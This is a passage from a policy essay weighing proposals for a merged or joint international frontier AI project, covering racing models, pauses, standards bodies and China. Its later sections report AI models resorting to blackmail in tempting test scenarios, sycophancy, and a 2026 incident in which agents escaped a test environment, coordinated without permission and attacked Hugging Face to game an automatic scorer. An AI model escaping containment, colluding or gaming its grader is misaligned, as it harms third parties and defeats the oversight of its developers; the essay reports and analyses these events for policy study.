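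Hoos and Irgens say that neither the gigafactories nor the Commission's "AI for Science" programme resembles CERN, and they describe the programme as largely a bundle of calls for research grants. They seem right about the gigafactories, which have no treaty, no long-term public funding and no main site where scientists work together. However, the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would also differ from CERN in some of these ways, because it would take money from companies, rest on EU law and spread much of its research across Europe. CAIRNE wants above all to keep industry out of the decisions, while the centre is more worried that a traditional public institution would be too slow and never turn its research into products.

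The United States also has a large public AI project that leaves the private labs in place, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them for scientific AI models and AI agents that help with research. The order also provides for partnerships with private companies. Its purpose is to speed up scientific discovery in fields such as fusion and new materials, and it does not restrict what the companies may train for themselves.

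### Studying models that others build

Chatham House examines a more modest version of a CERN for AI, which would do safety research and might build no frontier models. It would produce things companies have little reason to pay for, such as public tests of how robust a model is, tools for auditors, and data for detecting bias. It could also compare models from competing labs, which no single lab can do.

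To do this, the project would need its own data centres and what Chatham House calls privileged access to the labs' best models, training data and design information. The labs consider much of this a trade secret. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have volunteered to let selected researchers examine their models, but Chatham House doubts that such promises will mean much unless the law backs them. It cites aerospace, where safety rules require companies to share information.

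If access were voluntary, a lab that disliked the institute's findings could give it less access next time, and the institute couldn't get the same model elsewhere. Even if the labs cooperated, the institute would learn of new problems late. Chatham House shares the worry about drawing safety researchers away from the labs, and adds that good researchers might not want to work somewhere that is always behind. A legal right of access would stop labs from reducing access in this way, but it wouldn't solve the other problems. It might also increase the risk of theft, because some tests require a copy of the model, which someone could steal.

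Some research doesn't need the newest models. Chatham House suggests that this may be true of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do. A public laboratory that trained its own models, like the one the Centre for Future Generations wants, could also study them without asking anyone for permission. But its models would probably be weaker than the best private ones, and some dangers may appear only in the strongest models.

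### One project for pre-training only

A joint project could instead take over one stage of the labs' work. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (December 2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggested limiting a central project to pre-training and safety testing, and making it share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. They give this idea only a sentence, but a comment under their post describes a more detailed version called the "Pre-Training Project".

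The project would train the general model and test it for dangers that could cause a global catastrophe. It could do post-training (any training after pre-training) only as much as these two jobs required. More than five competing companies would then train the model further for their own customers, build the software that lets it use tools, check that it was safe for each use, and sell access. The project itself could not sell anything to the public. The hope is that Western developers would stop racing to build bigger models but still compete on price and quality.

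The boundary depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. Only the project would be allowed to increase the effective compute that goes into pre-training. If a company discovers an algorithm that needs only a third of the usual computation to get the same result, a run of 10^26 FLOP using that algorithm counts as 3 × 10^26. The company would have broken the rule without using any extra chips, and an inspector could find out only by examining its most closely guarded methods. A limit on raw computation would be easier to check but, like MAGIC's limit, would have to fall as algorithms improved.

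It may also be hard to say where pre-training ends. A company could take the shared model, train it on another enormous collection of text and describe this as adapting the model for its customers. The rule would need to limit the amount or kind of further training a company may do.

This matters more if later training drives much of the progress. The Centre for Future Generations already believed this in early 2025, and its argument for why Europe could catch up also weakens the case for the Pre-Training Project, because companies could all start from the same model and still race one another. They could train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, or let it use far more computing power on each problem. A limit on pre-training would still prevent any company from getting ahead by starting from a bigger model, but it would no longer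 determine how capable the final system could become.

The limit could cover all training, but computing power used at run time is harder to include, because there is no training run to inspect. The project could keep the weights and let companies adapt and run the model only on the project's computers. It could then see and limit how much computing power each company used. But it would also know what its customers were doing and could cut any of them off, which is the sort of power the project isn't supposed to have under the plan.

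Another difficulty is that the project could train AI agents to do AI research for its own use. These could be the most powerful systems in existence, and the companies would not have them, so keeping the project out of the market would not necessarily keep it weak. The comment acknowledges that more work is needed to find out whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a rule like this is easier to reverse than competition. A private lab that stops selling its best models loses customers to other labs, whereas a central project would keep sharing only because its rules required it.

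### Reserving the most dangerous abilities

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes giving the joint project a monopoly on only some frontier training. The monopoly would cover training runs that use more than a set amount of computation and aim at AI that could do a meaningful part of AI research or chip design, or could produce something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. He criticises earlier proposals, including his own, for banning all frontier training outside the project, since this would stop helpful systems along with dangerous ones.

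He worries most about automating AI research because it could set off an intelligence explosion. Developers might then go quickly from systems that are easy to control to ones that are not, and a small lead could become overwhelming. He thinks private companies could safely do a lot of other frontier work if the joint project kept the ability to automate AI research to itself.

He describes two versions of the rule. In the stricter one, a company needs permission for every run above the limit. It gets permission if the project trusts it and it accepts oversight and promises not to improve AI's ability to automate AI research. In the looser one, a company needs no permission but breaks the law if a model above the limit turns out to improve this ability meaningfully. Forethought's draft treaty follows the stricter version and would let the project change the limit as it learned more.

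MacAskill thinks this rule is enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such large runs. Inspectors could test a model at regular intervals during training, or work inside the company. Cheating would bring heavy penalties, perhaps prison, and honest companies could still make a lot of money. He compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which works even though nobody can list every possible fraud in advance.

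The comparison helps with borderline cases, but AI research may not be separate enough from other abilities. Much of it consists of writing and testing software, and coding tools are among the labs' most valuable products. A model that got much better at programming for banks would probably also get better at it for AI researchers. One reader commented under the note that it seems hard to draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. A strict rule might therefore cost the labs more than MacAskill expects, while a lenient one might allow most of what he wants to prevent. It also matters whether the law is based on aims or results, because a company could build a capable AI researcher without intending to.

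MacAskill himself notes that the list of banned abilities might leave out something dangerous, and that outsiders might train a permitted model to do what the rule forbids. Such retraining would be a particularly bad problem if companies published their weights, because no inspector could then see how people changed the models. The draft treaty requires the project's own models to be practically impossible to alter in this way. For the ban to work, permitted private models would probably need the same protection, and MacAskill is unsure whether any of this is technically feasible.

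He also proposes that governments pay for helpful abilities through grants, prizes or promises to buy systems that do not exist yet. His examples include AI that forecasts the effects of new technology or finds agreements that benefit both sides. He thinks these abilities could help people keep up with rapid change, and that access to them would give countries outside the project less reason to race. It might be worth accepting slightly more danger from other systems to get these abilities.

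### Central approval of larger training runs

Davidson and Hadshar also suggest that the labs could all continue, but that each would need permission from a central body before training a model significantly more capable than today's. Anyone could train models about as good as today's without permission. The central body could stop a dangerous training run before it started, whereas the standards body that Hassabis proposed could not if it only tested finished models.

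Nobody can be sure how capable a model will be before training it, so the central body would have to decide from a forecast or from the amount of computation planned. A limit on computation would have the same weaknesses as in the Pre-Training Project. A lab could also make many small improvements, none of them large enough to need permission. Regular tests during and after training would catch some of this, but the body would then have to supervise the labs constantly, not just approve occasional runs.

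A commenter under the post objects that rules this detailed are still a form of centralisation, because one body decides who may train which models and by what methods. In reply, Davidson and Hadshar's side reserves "centralisation" for a single project that does all the pre-training. That distinction seems worth keeping, since a body that only gives permission has no frontier model of its own and the labs would still check one another. But such a body would be an unusually powerful regulator rather than a joint project in the ordinary sense, because it would pool no chips and employ no one to build models.

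MacAskill's treaty, much like the later version of MAGIC, would have the joint project both develop AI and decide whether to approve other developers' training runs. The project would have good technical knowledge to judge those runs, but also an obvious reason to reject them.

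## Would one project reduce racing?

If the frontier labs merged into one project, they would no longer race one another, but outside developers could still race them. A merger would therefore help most if it left the joint project far ahead of everyone else. It would be less necessary if the labs could slow down while staying separate, as several of their leaders said in 2026 they wanted to do.

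### Why a narrow lead erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance is 30 per cent.

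How far the teams cut safety depends partly on their "enmity", or how much each minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. Let s be the leader's safety level, Δ its lead over the second team, and e the enmity between teams. The second team can win only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ, which makes its chance of a good outcome at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. When e = 1, this safety level equals the leader's lead.

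For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6, the second team has 0.5 and enmity is 1. If the second team drops safety altogether, it scores 0.5. The leader then wins only if its own safety is below 0.1, so the risk of disaster is at least 90 per cent. With a lead of 0.4, it could keep its safety just below 0.4, and the risk would fall to about 60 per cent.

A complementary project could make this worse. If a public lab joined the race with a capability of 0.55, it would cut the lead to 0.05 and raise the risk to at least 95 per cent. This result counts against building a European lab that almost catches up with OpenAI. A lab with a capability of only 0.3 would change nothing, because the second team would still be the leader's closest rival.

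But it assumes the public lab is as desperate to win as the companies. A lab that was happy for someone else to build safe AI would have no reason to cut safety to get ahead, so the leader would not have to respond. Lower enmity also helps the original two teams. If enmity fell to 0.5, the leader could raise its safety from 0.1 to 0.2 with the narrow lead and from 0.4 to 0.8 with the wide one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, including sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects.

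### Whether fewer teams are always safer

The effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
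| Only its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only its own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. When every team's capability is public, the danger is greater because teams in a larger field are usually closer in capability. The average gap between the top two is a third of the range of possible capability with two teams, but a sixth with five.

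As an exception, adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one will win. The exception probably doesn't describe today's labs, since they can buy access to one another's models and test them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

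A more recent model supports the same conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three things that affect whether labs race: they prefer rewards sooner rather than later, a disaster would mostly hurt other people, and there is a prize for coming first. A merger removes only the prize, and only among its members. A merged private company would still want its revenue soon and would still bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. Governments might care more about harm to their citizens, but that is a reason to give governments a say whether or not the labs merge.

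Some evidence also suggests that people cut corners when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who were losing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to what their opponent had done before, so one cautious player might have encouraged another to be cautious. But the participants were not running companies with investors and reputations to consider, so AI labs may behave differently.

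*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out a lot that matters for the choice between merging and competing. In its model, more safety always means less speed, whereas real customers may pay more for a reliable product. Teams in the model can merge without any loss, and a merged team has no internal rivalries, although Davidson and Hadshar point out that teams inside a single project could still race one another. The model also has no regulators. Its percentages are useful for comparing cases, but nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.1 would be.

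### What a project could do with a lead

A long lead would leave extra time for safety, and Brundage calls this time "breathing room". If the lead were long enough, a small outside project could not catch up even by ignoring safety completely.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why this time matters, using a framework from Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a "safety range", the most capable AI it could build safely, and a "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has built so far. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Racing moves the frontier faster, so researchers have less time to study models at each level of capability before the next level arrives. A racing developer may therefore reach a given level knowing less about safety than a slower one would, even if it spends just as much on safety each month.

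A developer three months ahead of the next one can pause for about three months before losing its lead. The best time to pause is probably late, when models are capable enough to show the problems researchers need to solve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models at the time could not deceive people well or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

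A merged project would have to save its lead for that later period and then use it. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that it would. If governments had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead than the separate labs would have had.

### How the labs behave now

No lab seems to have much of a lead. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a common set of tests. By the end of the month Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a blog post by the commentator Alberto, argues that these two companies now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. If so, a merger of just OpenAI and Anthropic might have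 a comfortable lead even if Google, Meta and xAI stayed out.

Test scores like these only cover publicly available models, and a lab may have a much better one in-house that its rivals don't learn about until later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies how this delay affects an agreement to slow down. The longer the delay, the further ahead a cheating firm can get before its rival notices and responds, so cheating becomes more attractive.

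Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 fits the breathing-room argument well. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic says it tries to put caution before speed, so if its pauses depend on its lead, other labs' pauses probably do too.

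Yet both leading labs stopped some of their work that summer, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more of its training, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

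So a lab can pause without merging, even when its rivals are close. But these pauses were partial, and they followed failures that the labs could hardly ignore. OpenAI's rivals also didn't wait for it. In late September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

A longer pause would be expensive. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. A joint project that took over the labs' data centres would also take on such bills, so it would face the same pressure to keep the chips in use unless governments agreed to pay for them to sit idle.

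### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 the public letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government support for tools that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause.

On 12 September, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the labs must improve their models more slowly, because AI now helps to build its own successors and because of the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer. He would not stop training altogether. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

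His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

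Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the predictions irresponsible.

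Musk's support was heavily qualified. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back might prevent some misuse, but it would also increase the delay that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warns about, because each lab would know less about what the others had built.

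OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a small example of the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this works in hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competitors also have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research. A merged project would lose most of these incentives because it would have no competitors.

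Letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, though, and the labs may not be doing even that fully. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the labs are not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also objects that Anthropic sets an example by staying near the front, which encourages everyone to go faster. Amodei admits that a leading lab has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

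### Rules instead of a merger

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose the law requires every team to have a safety level of at least 0.7. The team with a capability of 0.5 can then score at most −0.2, so the leader, with a capability of 0.6, can win with a safety level just below 0.8. The risk falls from at least 90 per cent to about 20 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent when a merger widened the lead to 0.4.

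This is a good argument against the claim that only a merger would help. But it works only if the rule binds every serious competitor, and nobody can measure safety as neatly as the argument assumes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that a regulator would also have to find out about internal models soon after the labs trained them.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for labs to stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and to resume only when they meet safety thresholds. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and pause if any lab's model failed, or the law could require them to test and pause. With a shared auditor, a lab that reported a problem would not fall behind, because its rivals would have to pause too. This would give the labs much of the relief from competitive pressure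 that a merger would, provided they all kept their word.

The labs' own plan is closer to the voluntary end. It builds on the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July, which he modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. He also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, while the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel".

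Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have, and without any, a lab that expected to fail its tests could leave.

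The US government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, the companies are expected to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and have a board committee oversee the results. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

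The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that because the accord's promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke them. But none of the accord's four commitments limits how fast a lab may go, so a company could keep all of them and still race.

Amodei's November essay asks Congress for laws that would require audits and embedded evaluators, set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and regulate the overall pace of the frontier. If such laws passed and worked, they would weaken the case for merging the American labs. Davidson and Hadshar think it is fairly feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing among Western labs, but they list this judgment as one of the ways they could be wrong. Events in 2026 give some support to both their view and their doubt.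 The labs agreed on much more than they had before, but they did not agree to any binding limit on speed.

### Racing with China

A rule or merger that covers only American labs leaves out China. Suppose a Chinese developer has a capability of 0.45 and enmity is still 1. If the two American labs at 0.6 and 0.5 merged and the project was no better than the stronger of them, the lead would grow from 0.1 to 0.15 and the risk would fall from 90 to 85 per cent. If pooling chips and researchers raised the project to 0.7, the risk would fall to 75 per cent. But if China merged its labs in response and reached 0.6, the lead would return to 0.1 and the risk to 90 per cent.

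American regulation has a similar problem. If both American labs had to keep their safety at 0.7 or higher, the Chinese developer could beat them by choosing anything below 0.55. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the frontier. How realistic this fear is depends on how far behind China is. In September Xiaomi claimed a score of about 46 for its best model on the Artificial Analysis index, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down, whereas Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are closing the gap.

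Davidson and Hadshar don't think anyone can say whether a merged Western project would intensify or ease the race with China. Pooling compute should speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which could let it slow down later. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow it down at the wrong time, and China might centralise faster than the United States could. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Their best guess is that merging would intensify the race. They would change their minds if China turned out to lack the chips to respond, or if the American merger went surprisingly smoothly.

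In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals would try to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat would deter such bids. They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. A merged project would be an especially obvious target, since an attacker could set back the whole Western effort at once. Several ordinary companies making gradual progress might look less threatening, though not if one of them was clearly about to automate AI research.

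Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that racing defeats its own purpose. People want to win because they expect superintelligence to give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. But if that is true, the losing side has good reason to risk a war to prevent it, and the winner may lose control of its own system or let a small group seize power at home. The authors think this makes the situation a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather hold back as long as it can be confident that the other is holding back too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other one does.

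Which of these is right depends on how much better winning is than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries for which a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. If the countries are equally matched and one that races alone is certain to finish first, racing alone has an expected value of 0.85, while holding back together gives each country 1 − W/2. Racing is therefore tempting only if W is above 0.3. Below that, the countries face a trust dilemma, and reliable inspections might be enough to stop the race.

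A bigger American lead would change this calculation for both sides. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of finishing first when both countries held back, it would be tempted to race only if W were above 0.75. China would be tempted if W were above about 0.19, provided racing could still guarantee it victory. So a merger that made the United States less tempted to race could make China more tempted, unless the American lead was so large that China had no real chance of catching up.

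Fear of losing could also lead officials to accept more risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. It also argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

### If China were a member

If China joined the project, the merger would include the only country that seems able to compete with the United States at the frontier. In the worked example, if the next developer outside had a capability of 0.2, the project would have a lead of at least 0.4 instead of 0.15. Hurrying would also be harder to justify, because nobody could say that China would get there first. Including China would therefore reduce racing much more than any merger of Western labs alone.

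Either China or the United States could learn the project's methods and then leave. A member planning to do this would have a reason to contribute as little and learn as much as possible. Brundage's idea of dividing technical secrets among the staff would limit the damage, but it would also make it harder for each side to see what the other was doing, which is one of the main reasons to work together.

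Neither the United States nor China has shown much sign of wanting such a project. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement but wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. In November neither government had signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a set of commitments on testing and warnings that six countries and ten companies backed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

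AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Domestic regulation would at least show whether inspectors can tell how fast a lab is progressing. Even if China were part of a joint project, data centres in both countries would have to be inspected so that each could know the other was not secretly training a better model elsewhere. If those inspections worked, the two governments could also agree to slow down without a joint project.

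## Would one project be safer and more secure?

A project with a long lead would have extra time for safety work, though that wouldn't guarantee a safe model. The project would also have to stop anyone from stealing its weights, which is a separate problem. A model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the lab that trained it, and a thief can retrain a well-behaved model to do harm. So a merger might make the models safer while making theft more likely, or the reverse.

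### Pooling the safety experts

Brundage thinks AI labs could build better and safer AI together, because the best safety engineer currently helps only one lab. He compares AI development today to a world in which one person has to construct each building alone, though nobody has all the skills the job needs.

The labs seem to have different strengths. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and puts it first in five of six areas, but OpenAI leads in assessing risks, partly because it runs a broader set of tests. A merged project could combine OpenAI's tests with Anthropic's safety framework. It could also use the labs' combined computing power to have AI systems search one another for faults. Brundage expects this kind of search to work better without the pressure to release products quickly.

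But a merger wouldn't necessarily keep the best of each lab. If Anthropic joined companies with lower grades, the new managers might settle on a policy in the middle. Nobody would then follow the stricter policy, and outsiders would have nothing to compare the project with.

### Draws from an urn

Another argument for merging is that fewer projects would mean fewer chances of building a dangerous system. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's research note compares developing an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous systems. If each draw has a 5 per cent chance of producing a dangerous one, the risk is 5 per cent with one project and 23 per cent with five. The commenter would prefer one tightly controlled project that inspects each system carefully and uses the safe ones to make the next draw safer.

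The risk depends on the number of risky systems, though, not the number of organisations. A merged project that trained five generations of models would still take that risk five times. It would reduce the risk only if it trained fewer dangerous models in total or checked each one better.

The argument also assumes that one dangerous system can do more harm than several safe ones can prevent. The commenter thinks this is likely because people are easy to kill or threaten, and engineered pandemics and some other technologies seem to favour the attacker. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that one good lab might instead save everyone by finding a way to align very capable models, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power. Other labs would then have to respond.

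These two views imply very different chances of success. Suppose each of five independent projects has a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment. If one success is enough, the chance of getting it is 92 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single project. If all five have to succeed, the chance is only 1 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar's side thinks one success would be enough at present, but that this could change once AI can design weapons capable of destroying the world. The commenter doubts that a company would give its solution to competitors, since it would be giving away valuable secrets. A merger has a real advantage here, because the whole project would have the solution from the start.

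All these calculations treat the projects as independent. But if the labs all train their models in much the same way, a hidden flaw in the method could make all five fail together. After a merger, such a flaw would affect all the work unless the project deliberately used several methods. A merger would also leave no other developer with both the experience to notice the flaw and the freedom to announce it. How much protection a merger would remove depends on how different the labs are now.

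### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so the tests could run.

Models from both labs shared some faults. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users too much). Models from both companies sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to be having delusions. In invented scenarios designed to tempt them, models from both companies also resorted to blackmail. The blackmail rate was 9 per cent for o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini, but Anthropic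 had to change the test for those two, so their results aren't comparable with the others.

Other faults differed between the two labs' models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, including advice on planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were easier than o3 and o4-mini to talk out of their safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more of what they said.

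So the labs are only partly independent of one another. In a later project involving Anthropic, researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between competing principles, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. Comparing the answers exposed contradictions in the written rules for how a model should behave. But models from the same company also disagreed, so a merged project could get some of this benefit by training several different models.

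The 2025 exercise is modest evidence that a rival finds faults the developer would miss. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, although some of Anthropic's tests covered situations that OpenAI's didn't. Bowman and colleagues said OpenAI's tests had taught them about limitations in Anthropic's models.

The two labs also had less access than colleagues in a merged project would. They tested models that were already on sale, and Anthropic couldn't use tests that relied on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic's testing software was built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors when using tools in about 6 per cent of the conversations. Bowman and colleagues concluded that such exchanges can reveal blind spots but take a lot of organising, and that publishing tests for others to use may be easier to scale.

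A merged project could avoid most of these practical problems, but it would make independent testing harder. Anthropic used Claude models to question the other models and score their answers. If there were only one family of frontier models, a project that tested this way would be using those models to check themselves, and the models doing the checking might share the faults that the tests were meant to find.

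### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known failure of 2026 is a harder test for both sides' arguments. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

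OpenAI had missed earlier signs too. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before, and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. A merger would have given more experts a chance to notice the behaviour, but it might also have put all frontier training under the monitoring system that failed.

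Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first, and the outside investigators who explained it didn't work for a rival lab. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they say they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Correcting a common account of the motive, they also found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept those answers.

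This weakens the claim that safety depends on having rival labs. A merged project could invite METR and Redwood to investigate, as OpenAI did. But the investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agreement did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were good enough. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication. They took no payment, which removed one reason to be lenient with the company.

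METR wants future investigations to cover the causes and the fixes as well. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and might need weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government could give them a legal right to do this at one project or at several labs. Without that right, a merged project would be worse than separate labs, because if it refused access, investigators could not examine any frontier models.

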